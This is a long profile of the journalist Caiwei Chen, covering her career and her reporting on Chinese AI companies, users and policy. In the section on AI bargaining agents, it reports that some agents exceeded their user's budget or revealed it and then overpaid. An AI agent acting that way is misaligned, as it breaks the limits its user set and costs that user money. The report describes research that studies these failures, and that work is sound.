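# Caiwei Chen: career and reporting on Chinese AI

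## Education and reporting before 2025

Caiwei Chen is a journalist who covers technology in China for MIT Technology Review, an MIT-owned magazine and website about emerging technology. Before joining the magazine in January 2025, she wrote about the Chinese internet for several years, first as a freelancer and then as a reporter at Rest of World, a nonprofit news site that covers technology outside the West.

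Most of the public information about Chen's education and reporting before 2025 comes from hiring notices in the trade press and the short biographies published alongside articles. Journalists usually supply these biographies themselves, so the biographies are decent evidence of where Chen worked but not of how good or influential the work was.

### Education

Chen comes from Xiangyang, a city in Hubei province in central China. The only detailed account of her education is in Roush (2023), *Rest of World hires Chen as China reporter*, a notice on Talking Biz News, a site about business journalism. She graduated from China Agricultural University in Beijing and the University of Colorado Denver, then went to Columbia University in New York for a master's degree in oral history. Roush did not give dates or her undergraduate subject, or say whether the first two universities awarded separate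 degrees or a joint one. When Chen next changed jobs, Roush (2025) confirmed in *MIT Tech Review hires Chen as a tech reporter* that she holds the Columbia master's, but did not mention the other two universities.

Oral historians record people's accounts of what they have lived through, usually in long interviews, and preserve the recordings as historical evidence. Their training is therefore largely in interviewing. In *Shuai Dang (2023)*, a Columbia student's profile, Dang had learned from earlier interviews with Chinese radio broadcasters that much depends on the interviewer's listening, and that the interviewer's words, emotions and behaviour affect the story the other person tells. According to Le, in *Student Feature*, another student profile, Columbia's oral history programme was the first of its kind in the United States and draws on several disciplines. Le came to it from social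 advocacy in Vietnam, having founded an organisation that invited people from marginalised groups to meet the public as human "books".

The biographies of Chen that TechNode, the Daily Dot and the Newmark journalism school have published do not mention the degree or link this training to Chen's later interest in ordinary internet users.

### Freelance work and Chaoyang Trap

By January 2025, Chen had been writing about the Chinese internet and technology for more than five years, Roush reported. She freelanced for the American publications Wired, Rolling Stone and Protocol, a technology news site. She also wrote for outlets that specialised in China or reported on it from nearby: the South China Morning Post, a Hong Kong newspaper; SupChina, which later became The China Project; Radii, a site on Chinese culture; and TechNode, which covers Chinese technology companies in English. Her biography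 in TechNode's *Author Archives* also lists Vice and describes her as a freelance writer on "society, the internet, and their intersections".

These lists include the names of outlets but no article titles or dates, so they do not show which outlet published Chen first or how often Chen wrote for each one.

Chen explained why she chose the subject in an early 2024 biography in Newmark J-School's *Meet the 25 media leaders and innovators of the inaugural AI Journalism Lab cohort*. She said she was fascinated by China's technology scene and online culture, and by how business practices and ideas cross borders through digital technology. She had published in English and Chinese, and wanted to reach readers on both sides of the Great Firewall, the controls that separate the Chinese internet from the rest of the world. She also said she was "more online than she would like", a line she later reused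 at the Daily Dot.

One freelance project, Chaoyang Trap, is better documented. It was an English-language newsletter on Substack, a platform for sending newsletters directly to subscribers. Its makers announced it on the community website MetaFilter in April 2021, after two issues, in the post *The Chaoyang Trap* (2021). They described it as a group chat in the form of a newsletter. They planned to explore one niche of contemporary China roughly every two weeks, preferring "marginal subcultures, tiny obsessions, and unexpected connections". An issue could include field notes, illustrations, photo essays, ethnographies (close descriptions of how a group lives) and screenshots of the contributors' own chats.

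The newsletter covered odd subjects, as its announcement had promised. A MetaFilter member recommended it that June in a discussion also titled *The Chaoyang Trap* (2021), pointing to its latest issue, which covered Wikipedia entries and fashion among older people. Another reader in the discussion valued the newsletter for information that had not appeared in any of the usual places.

Chaoyang Trap also dealt with more serious subjects. In Far & Near's *Issue #9*, published jointly with Chaoyang Trap, three editors compared how the mainstream press and social media had covered a lockdown in China. They collected memorable sounds and images that had circulated before censors intervened, and the Chaoyang Trap writers commented on each story. One of the three editors, Yan, belonged to both newsletters.

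It is unclear how much of this was Chen's work. Roush called her a regular contributor in 2023, and her own biography from early 2024 described her role in the newsletter in the past tense, but neither source identifies an issue or an article as hers. Chen also hosted a podcast in Mandarin before May 2023. According to Roush, its theme was how different cultures "mutate online". Chen's 2024 biography calls her a podcaster, but neither it nor Roush names the podcast.

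### Rest of World

Rest of World hired Chen as its China reporter in May 2023. Roush announced the appointment on 9 May, and Chen was to start on 16 May. Talking Biz News noted that she would work from New York and report to Rest of World's China editor in Asia. This is the first staff job in journalism listed in the notices and biographies.

The post suited Chen's earlier work. Rest of World covers technology and the people who use it in countries that Western technology reporting tends to neglect, and Chen described her work there as "human stories at the intersection of tech, culture, and society". Her biographies from this period do not cite individual articles or mention AI as a subject of her reporting. The earliest dated sign of her professional interest in AI is her place on a training course in 2024.

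### The AI Journalism Lab

That course was the AI Journalism Lab at the City University of New York's Craig Newmark Graduate School of Journalism. J+, the school's professional development arm, ran it with Nikita Roy, host of the podcast Newsroom Robots, who led the programme. Microsoft, which sells generative AI products, paid for it, and participants attended free. Newmark J-School's *Unlocking the future of journalism with the AI Journalism Lab* described a plan to alternate lectures on generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other material on request) with practical sessions. Each participant would also complete a final project on an AI topic of their choice, with help from a coach.

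The Lab ran from 26 April to 28 June 2024 and from 27 September to 11 October. It met online except for two days in New York in early May. It was a pilot, and the school has since run courses on the same model for newsroom leaders and for people building AI tools, as described in Newmark J-School's *AI Journalism Labs*.

The school aimed the course at people with management responsibilities in news organisations or universities. Most of the 25 participants ran an organisation, department or project, such as a broadcaster in Mongolia, the photography department of the Associated Press, or AI projects at Der Spiegel and The Economist. Chen was the only participant the school listed simply as a reporter.

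The Lab dealt with AI as a newsroom tool, not with the companies that build it, so its link to Chen's later coverage of Chinese AI is loose. The evidence that she used AI tools herself is stronger. In February 2025, The Open Notebook's *Key Questions for Journalists to Consider Before Using Generative AI*, a guide for science journalists, used a case from Chen's own work as its example of how generative AI can make it easier to gather information.

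### Leaving Rest of World

Chen's job at Rest of World ended in 2024, but no public source gives the exact date or the reason. The Newmark school still listed her as a reporter for the site when it introduced the participants, sometime between mid-February, when applications opened, and the first session on 26 April.

The next sign of a change is in the programme for an online event where eight of the participants presented their final projects. Newmark J-School's *AI Journalism Lab Showcase* lists Chen as a freelance journalist. The page has no date, but the label was probably accurate at the time, because the school had updated other speakers' jobs too. It described Dustin Block as a "former" employee of Graham Media Group and listed Selymar Colón at a different company than before.

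By 19 November 2024 Chen was writing for the Daily Dot, an American news site about internet culture. Three days later, *Rest of World hires Lo as China reporter* (Roush, 2024) reported that Rest of World had hired Kinling Lo, previously a Beijing correspondent for the South China Morning Post. Lo may have replaced Chen, but Roush called Lo "a" China reporter and did not mention a predecessor, so the site may have been adding to its staff. Chen most likely left Rest of World between the spring and the middle of November. The Daily Dot article alone would not establish this, since reporters with staff jobs sometimes write for a second outlet.

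### The Daily Dot

The biography on The Daily Dot's *Caiwei Chen* page described Chen as a reporter on "tech, the internet, and society" and did not mention China. Her article for the site on 19 November 2024, *Bluesky users are cheering their exodus from X*, was also unrelated to China. She said in a post the same day that she had written it.

The article was about Bluesky, a social network that was growing quickly as people left X, formerly Twitter, after the American presidential election. Its activity had risen nearly sevenfold in two months. Some users complained that Bluesky was deleting accounts that raised money for people in Gaza, or marking them as spam. One of these users, Molly Shah, had seen this happen to more than a dozen accounts, all of which appeared to be sharing links to the fundraising site GoFundMe.

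Shah wrote to Bluesky on 12 November and received an answer five days later. The company said that gaining many followers quickly, among other behaviour, could trigger its automated spam filters. Posting fundraising links beneath unrelated posts could lead to a warning label or deletion. People appealing for emergency help were likely to do these things. They would then open new accounts, post the same appeals and lose those accounts too. Shah feared this would continue as long as users did not know the reason. Shah had found no proof that Bluesky was targeting Palestinians, but believed they were losing accounts at much higher rates than other users. Bluesky replied that Gazans were welcome to build a following and raise funds, and that it was working to reduce mistaken flags.

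The article also covered fundraising. Organisers on X said donations to Palestinians had fallen sharply as American users left. Workshops4Gaza, a collective that raises funds through online classes, opened a Bluesky account on 17 November but decided to stay on X.

The article's explanation of the spam filters is solid because it rests on the company's own reply. Its claims about scale are weaker, since Shah compared deletion rates from personal observation and the organisers gave no figures for the fall in donations. The article also attributes two quotations about the lack of Palestinian posts on Bluesky to different people, although both have the same username and nearly the same wording.

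Chen freelanced briefly. On 2 January 2025, Roush reported that she would start at MIT Technology Review the following week and described her as a former Rest of World reporter, without mentioning the Daily Dot.

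## The post at MIT Technology Review

### The appointment

When Roush announced Chen's appointment on 2 January 2025, he described her subject only as China technology. MIT Technology Review's job advert *Reporter* (2024), dated 29 August 2024, describes the work in much more detail. It names neither the departing reporter nor a successor, but its description fits the post Chen took.

The magazine wanted a reporter to cover the "China tech beat", including industry, policy and diplomacy. It aimed to be the default source for news of China's AI industry. The reporter would also cover chip production, drones and autonomous weapons, climate technology, supply chains and social networks. The central story was the growing rivalry between China and the United States, told through the industries that serve each country's interests. The job required a bachelor's degree and three years' experience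 in journalism, and the magazine preferred people who knew Mandarin. Applicants had to explain how they would cover the beat and propose three in-depth stories.

Chen's experience easily met the formal requirements, but the subjects she had covered were a looser match for the advert. She had mostly written about online culture, and social networks were only one of the subjects the magazine listed. The advertised job also included covering AI, which helps to explain why she has written about it so often since, although her earlier biographies do not mention it.

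### Zeyi Yang and China Report

Chen's predecessor was Zeyi Yang. His speaker profile on the magazine's events site lists him as the China reporter, covering technology in China and East Asia. He wrote about semiconductors, electric vehicles, generative AI and social media, and also wrote the magazine's China Report newsletter.

Yang moved to Wired. KCRW, a public radio station in California, introduced him as a Wired reporter in *The Chinese AI startup disrupting the tech industry*, a segment on DeepSeek. His departure date and reason for leaving are not public. The advert listed writing China Report among the new reporter's duties, so he had probably left or given notice by the end of August 2024.

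The advert therefore shows that the magazine meant to continue the newsletter, but there is little sign that Chen took it over. No issue under her name is known, and Roush did not mention the newsletter when he announced her appointment. A sign-up page for China Report, MIT Technology Review's *When tech and control collide*, was still online in June 2026 and offered an issue every Tuesday morning. That is weak evidence that the newsletter was still being published, since such pages often stay up after a newsletter stops, and this one lists neither a writer nor the date of the latest issue.

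The January/February 2026 print issue, MIT Technology Review's *10 Breakthrough Technologies* (2026), had three columns that shared their names with the magazine's newsletters: The Algorithm, The Spark and The Checkup. Other members of staff wrote all three, and there was no China Report column. The China Report newsletter most likely stopped or paused when Yang left, though the magazine may have continued it for a time under another writer.

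It is also unclear whether Chen has written for The Download, the magazine's daily newsletter. The print magazine's opening section of short pieces has the same name. In the January/February 2026 issue, that section included an AI reporter's "current obsessions". The year before, Chen had written a similar list of three things she was enjoying, which the magazine's Italian edition published in translation on 23 April 2025. Her list may have come from the print section, so it is not evidence that she wrote for the newsletter.

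### Interviews, events and special projects

DeepSeek drew worldwide attention within weeks of Chen's arrival. On 31 January 2025, probably at the end of her fourth week, she discussed the company on The Take, Al Jazeera's daily interview podcast. The 18-minute episode, *How did China's DeepSeek outsmart ChatGPT?* (2025), covered DeepSeek's claim to have matched ChatGPT faster and at a fraction of the cost. Kevin Hirten guest-hosted, and Al Jazeera listed Chen as the only guest.

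She also took part in a subscriber roundtable on DeepSeek with Charlotte Jee, the magazine's news editor, and Will Douglas Heaven, its senior editor for AI. She has written articles about the company as part of her reporting on Chinese AI.

In April 2025 the magazine published Chen's interview with Kathleen Hicks, who had been US deputy defense secretary, the second most senior post at the Pentagon. The interview took Chen well away from internet culture and towards the rivalry between governments that the magazine had made central to the job.

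Chen's author page in the Italian edition lists 12 pieces published in translation between April 2025 and January 2026. Eight are about AI, and some of those have no obvious connection with China. One covers the launch of Google's Gemini 3 model. Another reports research on AI agents that negotiate prices for people, where having the less advanced agent could cost a person money. In a first-person essay, Chen describes coming round to AI "slop", a dismissive term for mass-produced AI content, after talking to well-known creators of it.

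The remaining four pieces include a report on what China will do with the worn-out batteries of its first electric cars and a profile of Cathy Tie, described in the headline as the bride of "China's Frankenstein", the scientist who created gene-edited babies. These 12 translations are only a selection and may have been published later than the English originals, so they are a better guide to the variety of Chen's work than to the share each topic takes up.

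The advertised job also included helping with special projects, and Chen contributed to at least two around the start of 2026. One was *10 Breakthrough Technologies*, the magazine's annual list of the technologies its newsroom expects to bring the biggest changes. Chen wrote the entry on sodium-ion batteries, which are cheaper and safer than lithium batteries and use more abundant material. The other was the magazine's AI writers' predictions for AI in 2026. The Italian edition credits the piece to her colleague Rhiannon Williams but includes it on Chen's page, so Chen presumably contributed.

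### Using AI as a reporter

Chen described her use of generative AI to The Open Notebook for its guide of 18 February 2025. Her most detailed example was her project for the AI Journalism Lab, in which she and a collaborator tracked unusual data-related jobs in China. They asked ChatGPT to help them write a crawler, a program that goes through web pages and collects information, in this case job postings. Chen kept asking it to explain, as if to a first-year university student, why the code worked.

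This was sensible, because a reporter who does not understand a crawler cannot easily tell whether it is missing postings or counting some twice. But it was not an independent check, because ChatGPT had helped write the code and could make the same mistake when explaining it.

The project also links the Lab more closely to Chen's later work. It had to be on an AI topic, so the jobs probably involved preparing or handling data for AI systems. If so, this is the earliest known example of Chen researching China's AI industry, though she was taking a course at the time and may not have been preparing an article.

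Chen also used ChatGPT for more routine tasks. When she had a lot of research for a feature, she sometimes used it to orient herself. She also used it to explain jargon and to help her recall long material, such as books. She did not mention using it to draft articles.

Her one clear limit was that ChatGPT's answers are not authoritative, but she did not describe how she checked them. The guide's more specific advice came from other people. Nicola Jones, a freelance science reporter, recommended going to primary sources and talking to people. At The Marshall Project, an American news organisation that covers criminal justice, journalists used ChatGPT to summarise prison policies on banned books, and staff checked the results twice.

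Checking is particularly important when someone uses a chatbot to help them remember a book. A language model produces likely answers from patterns in its training data, so it can invent a plausible passage or argument. A reporter who has read the book might notice, but faded memories are unreliable, so the reporter would still need to check the book before using the detail in an article.

Chen's remarks did not cover protecting sources either, which is important for anyone reporting on China. The guide warned that anything a user types into a chatbot could become training material and reappear in an answer to someone else. José Nieves, editor-in-chief of the Cuban publication elTOQUE, said his team kept protected sources' information, and sometimes even its writers' names, out of these tools.

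Chen's attitude to generative AI was moderate for the time. The guide cited a survey from May 2024 in which 45 per cent of 3,016 journalists had used generative AI at least a little. Jones was more cautious and did not use it for reporting, arguing that journalists have to be right and say something new, and that AI could not do either.

Chen also saw a possible benefit for readers, the only use she discussed that was for them and not for reporters. Her evidence was anecdotal. Parents had told her that ChatGPT could help children with dyslexia by turning an article into a conversation, which the children found easier to learn from than the written text.

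### Present role

The latest confirmation of Chen's job title is the staff list in MIT Technology Review's January/February 2026 issue, which the magazine completed in early December 2025. It lists her as a reporter covering China. The other two reporters were Grace Huckins, who covered AI, and Rhiannon Williams, who covered news. Four colleagues had the higher title of senior reporter, including James O'Donnell, who covered AI and hardware. Several others on the list also covered AI, but only Chen was assigned to China.

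The magazine was still publishing articles under her name on 21 April 2026. She may also have written a later article from MIT Technology Review (2026) about AI-made short dramas in China. The topic fits her beat, but a summary of the article dated 15 May 2026 does not name the writer. There is no known announcement that she has left the magazine or joined another employer, but no public source from the second half of 2026 confirms that she is still there.

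## What Chen has reported and argued about Chinese AI

Most of Chen's articles on Chinese AI are about either the companies, which compete without free access to the best American chips, or the people who use AI products and make money from them. She has written much less about the risks of AI.

### DeepSeek and the shortage of chips

MIT Technology Review published Chen's first major article on Chinese AI, *How a top Chinese AI model overcame US sanctions*, on 24 January 2025, four days after the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1. R1 is a reasoning model, a language model trained to work through a problem in written steps before it answers. It is also open-weight, meaning anyone can download, run and adapt its trained parameters. Chen often calls such models "open-source", though their makers usually don't release the training data.

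Chen examined how DeepSeek had built a low-cost rival to o1, OpenAI's reasoning model, while the United States was restricting exports of advanced chips. Zihan Wang, a former DeepSeek employee, told her that the company had reworked its training process to put less strain on its chips. Nvidia had made those chips for the Chinese market and capped their speed at half that of its top products. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment, said the export controls had forced Chinese companies to use computing power far more efficiently.

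Chen concluded that U.S. export controls seemed to be driving companies like DeepSeek to innovate, although Washington had meant to weaken them. But her article also reported that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had stockpiled Nvidia A100 chips before the United States banned their export to China. It cited estimates of over 10,000 chips from the Chinese outlet 36Kr and at least 50,000 from the consultant Dylan Patel. DeepSeek therefore had more chips than most Chinese startups, though few by American standards, so its success is weak evidence of what the other startups could do.

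On 4 February, Chen wrote about four other companies, Stepfun, ModelBest, Zhipu and Infinigence AI, in *Four Chinese AI startups to watch beyond DeepSeek*. Two of them were working on the hardware problem. ModelBest made models small enough to run on phones, and Infinigence wrote software that lets chips from different manufacturers work together.

Her most substantial early report is *China built hundreds of AI data centers to catch the AI boom. Now many stand unused*, published on 26 March 2025. She interviewed contractors, project managers and an executive at a company that sells servers. One interviewee, Xiao Li, had moved from property into data centres in 2023, when traders were boasting about the restricted Nvidia chips they could get. By the time he spoke to Chen, everyone seemed to be selling chips, with few buyers.

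Companies and local governments had announced more than 500 data centre projects in 2023 and 2024, and at least 150 of the new centres were running by the end of 2024. But the Chinese outlets Jiazi Guangnian and 36Kr reported that up to 80 per cent of the newly built computing capacity was idle. The monthly rent for a server with eight Nvidia H100 chips had fallen from about 180,000 yuan to 75,000.

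China had many idle chips despite a shortage, which Chen attributed to investors building the wrong data centres in the wrong places. They had expected to rent out capacity for training large models, but after DeepSeek's success many companies stopped training their own and adapted existing ones. Demand moved towards running models for users, who want quick answers, so centres near large cities had an advantage over those built in remote regions for cheap electricity. Jimmy Goodrich, an adviser to the RAND Corporation, blamed inexperienced investors who had followed the hype.

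The 80 per cent figure is an upper estimate from other news organisations and covers only new capacity. The fall in rents is better evidence of a glut because it shows what customers were willing to pay.

Chen has reported repeatedly on DeepSeek's efforts to make its models more efficient. In October 2025 she covered a DeepSeek model that stores written information as images instead of text tokens, the small units language models normally divide text into. MIT Technology Review presented this as a possible way to improve AI's memory. An image can represent a passage in fewer units, so a model can keep more of a long conversation available with the same amount of computing.

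### Why Chinese labs give models away

By early 2026 Chen was writing about openness as a strategy shared by most of the industry. *What's next for Chinese open-source AI*, published that February, began with Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. It came close to Anthropic's Claude Opus, a leading American closed model, on some early tests, at roughly a seventh of the price. Alibaba's Qwen models had also overtaken Meta's Llama series in total downloads on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models.

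*China's open-source bet*, published on 21 April, explains why releasing open models makes commercial sense. American companies mostly keep their models on their own servers and charge for access. Chinese companies let developers download models, run them on their own hardware and change them. According to Choo, who reported on the article for the South Korean outlet DigitalToday, Chen treated R1 as the turning point because it narrowed the gap with American labs and won developers' goodwill. Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), Moonshot, Alibaba and MiniMax then followed the same strategy.

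The next step in the argument is that a lab with too few chips can run fewer experiments and struggles to serve millions of customers from its own machines. Releasing the weights eases both problems. Users run the model on their own hardware, and outside developers find faults, build tools and adapt the model to jobs the lab had no time for. The lab can use what they learn in its next version. A better model attracts more developers, some of whom will eventually pay for the lab's hosted service or for help using the model.

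*Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission on China, described much the same cycle, in which wide adoption leads to improvements that lead to further adoption. Luong added that Chinese labs charge far less for their best products than foreign competitors do. By March 2026, developers had made more than 100,000 derivatives of Qwen, the largest family of derivatives on Hugging Face.

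That number shows that many people are adapting Qwen, but not that Alibaba gains much from it. A company that downloads a model doesn't have to pay its maker, and may never report what it has changed. Openness also does little to help with training the next model, which is the most expensive stage, because the lab must still find enough chips. The strategy therefore depends on earning income from the models' popularity before the money for training runs out.

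The strategy was still in place in late 2026. The best open-weight models were Chinese, though some months behind the strongest American systems. In August, Fortune's commentary *Has the AI race shifted from U.S. vs. China* (2026) asked whether the contest was now between open and closed AI, and urged the American and Chinese governments to treat civilian AI as a global public good.

### AI in daily life

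Chen's articles about users are closer to her earlier work on the Chinese internet. *How DeepSeek became a fortune teller for China's youth*, from March 2025, is about young people who asked R1 to read their fate. Many used bazi, a traditional system based on the year, month, day and hour of a person's birth. They shared the readings online and swapped advice on how to word the questions. The article is good evidence that people did this and that they often wanted reassurance about work and the future, but it doesn't establish how many believed the answers.

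*Chinese universities want students to use more AI, not less*, from July 2025, is better supported by statistics. Chen began with Lorraine He, a 24-year-old law student whose teachers had warned against AI two years earlier and now encouraged it within limits. A survey by the Mycos Institute, a Chinese education research group, found that only 1 per cent of university staff and students never used AI tools in their work, and nearly 60 per cent used them several times a week or more.

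The magazine also reviewed the AI strategies of 46 leading Chinese universities. Almost all had added general AI courses, AI degrees or AI literacy training within the past year. Liu Bingyu, a law professor in Beijing, told students to treat the technology as an instructor, brainstorming partner, secretary and devil's advocate. Because the review covered top universities, it is weak evidence about poorer colleges, and adding courses does not prove that students learn more.

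Chen also turned from chatbots to AI agents, which use software to carry out tasks in several steps instead of only answering questions. Manus, released to a small group of users in March 2025, made agents popular in China. Chen tested it that month on three tasks: listing reporters who cover Chinese technology, finding two-bedroom flats in New York, and suggesting candidates for the magazine's annual list of young innovators. She compared it to a capable intern. She found that it responded well to correction and explained its work clearly, but it sometimes cut corners, and paywalls and tests that check whether a user is human hindered it. Her three tasks were enough to find typical faults but too few to measure how often they occur.

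By June, when she wrote *Manus has kick-started an AI agent boom in China*, several Chinese startups were selling general-purpose agents. Most built a system around an existing language model rather than training their own. The system divided a job into steps and gave the model tools such as a web browser. Manus used Claude, an American model that Anthropic does not offer in China, and sought customers abroad first. It is fair to call this a Chinese AI boom because the founders and engineers were Chinese, but their products still depended partly on American technology.

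OpenClaw, a free AI agent that can take control of a user's computer, brought agents to a much larger Chinese public in early 2026. Installing it takes some technical skill, and Chen's March article, *Hustlers are cashing in on China's OpenClaw AI craze*, is about people who do it for a fee. Feng Qingyang, a 27-year-old software engineer in Beijing, advertised remote installation on a second-hand marketplace in January and left his job at the end of February. When Chen wrote about him, his business had more than 100 employees and had handled 7,000 orders at about 248 yuan ($34) each.

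Those figures imply total sales of roughly $240,000, which is a lot for a few weeks' work but not when spread across 100 employees. The business also depended on OpenClaw remaining difficult to install. Security was another problem, because customers who could not set up the software themselves were unlikely to understand what they were allowing it to do on their computers.

In April Chen reported on how small online shops use AI. Accio, a tool from Alibaba, helps sellers research a product and find a factory to make it. Mike McClary, an American seller, used it to bring back a torch he had stopped selling years before. After he discussed the design with Accio, it suggested a smaller, dimmer version and found a manufacturer in Ningbo that could make it for about $2.50, compared with $17 for the original. Part of that saving came from making a simpler torch, so it cannot all be attributed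 to the tool. Alibaba also has an interest in the advice because it runs the marketplace where the factories advertise.

### Chen's stated views

Chen gave her fullest opinion on Chinese AI in November 2025, in an exchange of letters with John Thornhill, a technology columnist at the Financial Times. The two publications ran it as *The State of AI: Is China about to win the race?*

Thornhill thought that betting against China might be as rash as betting against America. He noted that China held 69.7 per cent of AI patents in 2023. The share of the world's top AI researchers working in China had risen from 11 per cent in 2019 to 28 per cent in 2022, while the share working in the United States had fallen from 59 to 42 per cent. American institutions still produced more notable models, 40 against China's 15 in 2024, but Chinese labs had learned to achieve more with fewer resources. Thornhill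 expected China to do best at applying AI, especially in robots and drones, where its manufacturing strength would help.

Chen agreed about applications but questioned what it would mean to win. She drew on the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who argues that a country's long-term advantage from a general-purpose technology depends on how widely and deeply the technology spreads through its economy. She thought China was well placed on that measure because local governments and large companies were already using reasoning models, universities were teaching students to use AI, and the public was unusually optimistic about it.

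She was more cautious about the most advanced research. Chips remained China's biggest bottleneck, and domestic manufacturers had not matched the best foreign products. The shortage had pushed companies to pool computing power, work efficiently and release open-weight models. She also doubted whether public optimism would survive slower economic growth. She concluded that the United States might keep its lead in speed and experimentation while China shaped how people use AI in daily life.

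The two writers disagreed less than the title suggests. Thornhill accepted Chen's distinction between speed and supremacy, and both expected China's strength to lie in putting AI to use. Chen's evidence mostly concerns adoption, which weakens her case because Ding's theory is about the economic advantage that adoption eventually brings. Officials can install a reasoning model quickly without becoming more productive. Chen herself had reported on data centres that sat idle after local governments rushed to invest in a fashionable technology.

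Her other notable opinion piece, *How I learned to stop worrying and love AI slop* (December 2025), is about the cheap, strange AI videos that had filled social media, and has little to do with China. Chen at first disliked nearly all of these videos, and had mistaken a clip of rabbits bouncing on a trampoline for real. But friends kept sending her examples, and she began to find some of them inventive, so she interviewed people who made them. Wenhui Lim, an architectural designer turned full-time AI artist, described a competition among creators to see how weird their videos could get.

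Chen came to see the best of this work as a form of internet culture with its own styles and jokes. Her interviews support that view of the creators she met, who were successful and cared about the results. Those creators are not typical of the accounts that post AI videos in bulk for advertising money, which are a large part of what people dislike about slop.

### Risks and censorship

Chen's most direct article on a risk from AI is *When AIs bargain, a less advanced agent could cost you*, from June 2025. It covered *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025), an experiment on what happens when buyers and sellers both let AI agents negotiate for them.

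The researchers tested nine models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba. Each model played both buyer and seller against every model, including itself. The researchers collected the prices of 100 real products (electronics, vehicles and property) and used 50 of the products in the negotiations. Both agents knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost. The buyer had one of five budgets, from 20 per cent above the retail price to 20 per cent below the wholesale cost. The agents had up to 30 rounds to agree.

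To estimate what a weak agent costs its user, the researchers used DeepSeek-R1 as the strong model and compared 39 negotiations that ended in a deal under every pairing. Buyers with weaker agents paid about 2 per cent more than when R1 was on both sides. Sellers with weaker agents accepted 9.5 per cent less on average, and 14 per cent less when the agent was GPT-3.5, an old OpenAI model. Zhu and colleagues called this a loss of profit, but their figures are differences in price. Because the seller's costs stay the same, the proportional loss of profit would be larger.

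Some agents also broke their instructions. Alibaba's smallest model in the main test exceeded the buyer's budget in nearly 12 per cent of cases, compared with 1.7 per cent for R1. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* gives the example of a buyer who hoped to spend $500 on an iPhone and whose agent agreed to pay $900. Agents with generous budgets often accepted the first affordable price, and some revealed their budget and then paid more than the retail price.

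The experiment is a good reason not to give today's weaker agents a bank card, but its percentages may not hold in real shops. The researchers had GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, estimate the wholesale costs, and they deliberately did little to improve the agents' instructions. Several of the models were already old when Chen wrote about them. The concern about inequality doesn't depend on the exact figures, though, because companies will often be able to afford better agents than their customers can.

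In November 2025 Chen reported in MIT Technology Review on a smaller, "de-censored" version of R1 made by Multiverse Computing, a Spanish company. Chinese rules require AI companies to keep their models' answers in line with the law and "socialist values", so R1 refuses some political questions or gives the official line. Multiverse used mathematics from quantum physics to map the connections inside the model, then removed some of them. The company said this made R1 55 per cent smaller with little loss of ability.

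Multiverse tested the result on about 25 sensitive questions, including one about the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989. OpenAI's GPT-5 judged the answers, and Multiverse said they were as factual as those of Western models. Chen also interviewed Thomas Cao, a technology policy scholar at Tufts University, who doubted that anyone could remove the censorship completely. It affects every stage of a model's development, starting with the choice of training data. Cao's objection is strong, since 25 questions on well-known subjects cannot reveal what a model never learned or how it slants less obvious topics.

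None of these articles deals with the possibility that advanced AI could escape human control or cause a catastrophe. Chen's closest known statement on AI safety is a short note from April 2025 on *Doomers*, Matthew Gasda's play based on the OpenAI board's attempt to remove Sam Altman in 2023. She called it a solid attempt to capture Silicon Valley's AI frenzy and the world's "moral panic" over AI, but found it wordy. She used the phrase to describe the mood around the play, so it doesn't establish whether she thinks the fears are justified.

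### Work outside AI

In her other reporting, Chen often covers what happened after a Chinese success or scandal. In December 2025 she reported that hundreds of thousands of electric-car batteries were wearing out and that some ended up in unlicensed workshops, which took them apart without proper safety measures. During the tariff dispute of spring 2025, she reported on Chinese factories that had gone viral on TikTok by offering goods directly to American shoppers. In May 2025 she profiled the entrepreneur Cathy Tie and covered Tie's relationship with the gene-editing scientist He Jiankui, who had been to prison for his experiment and was again seeking attention for his work.
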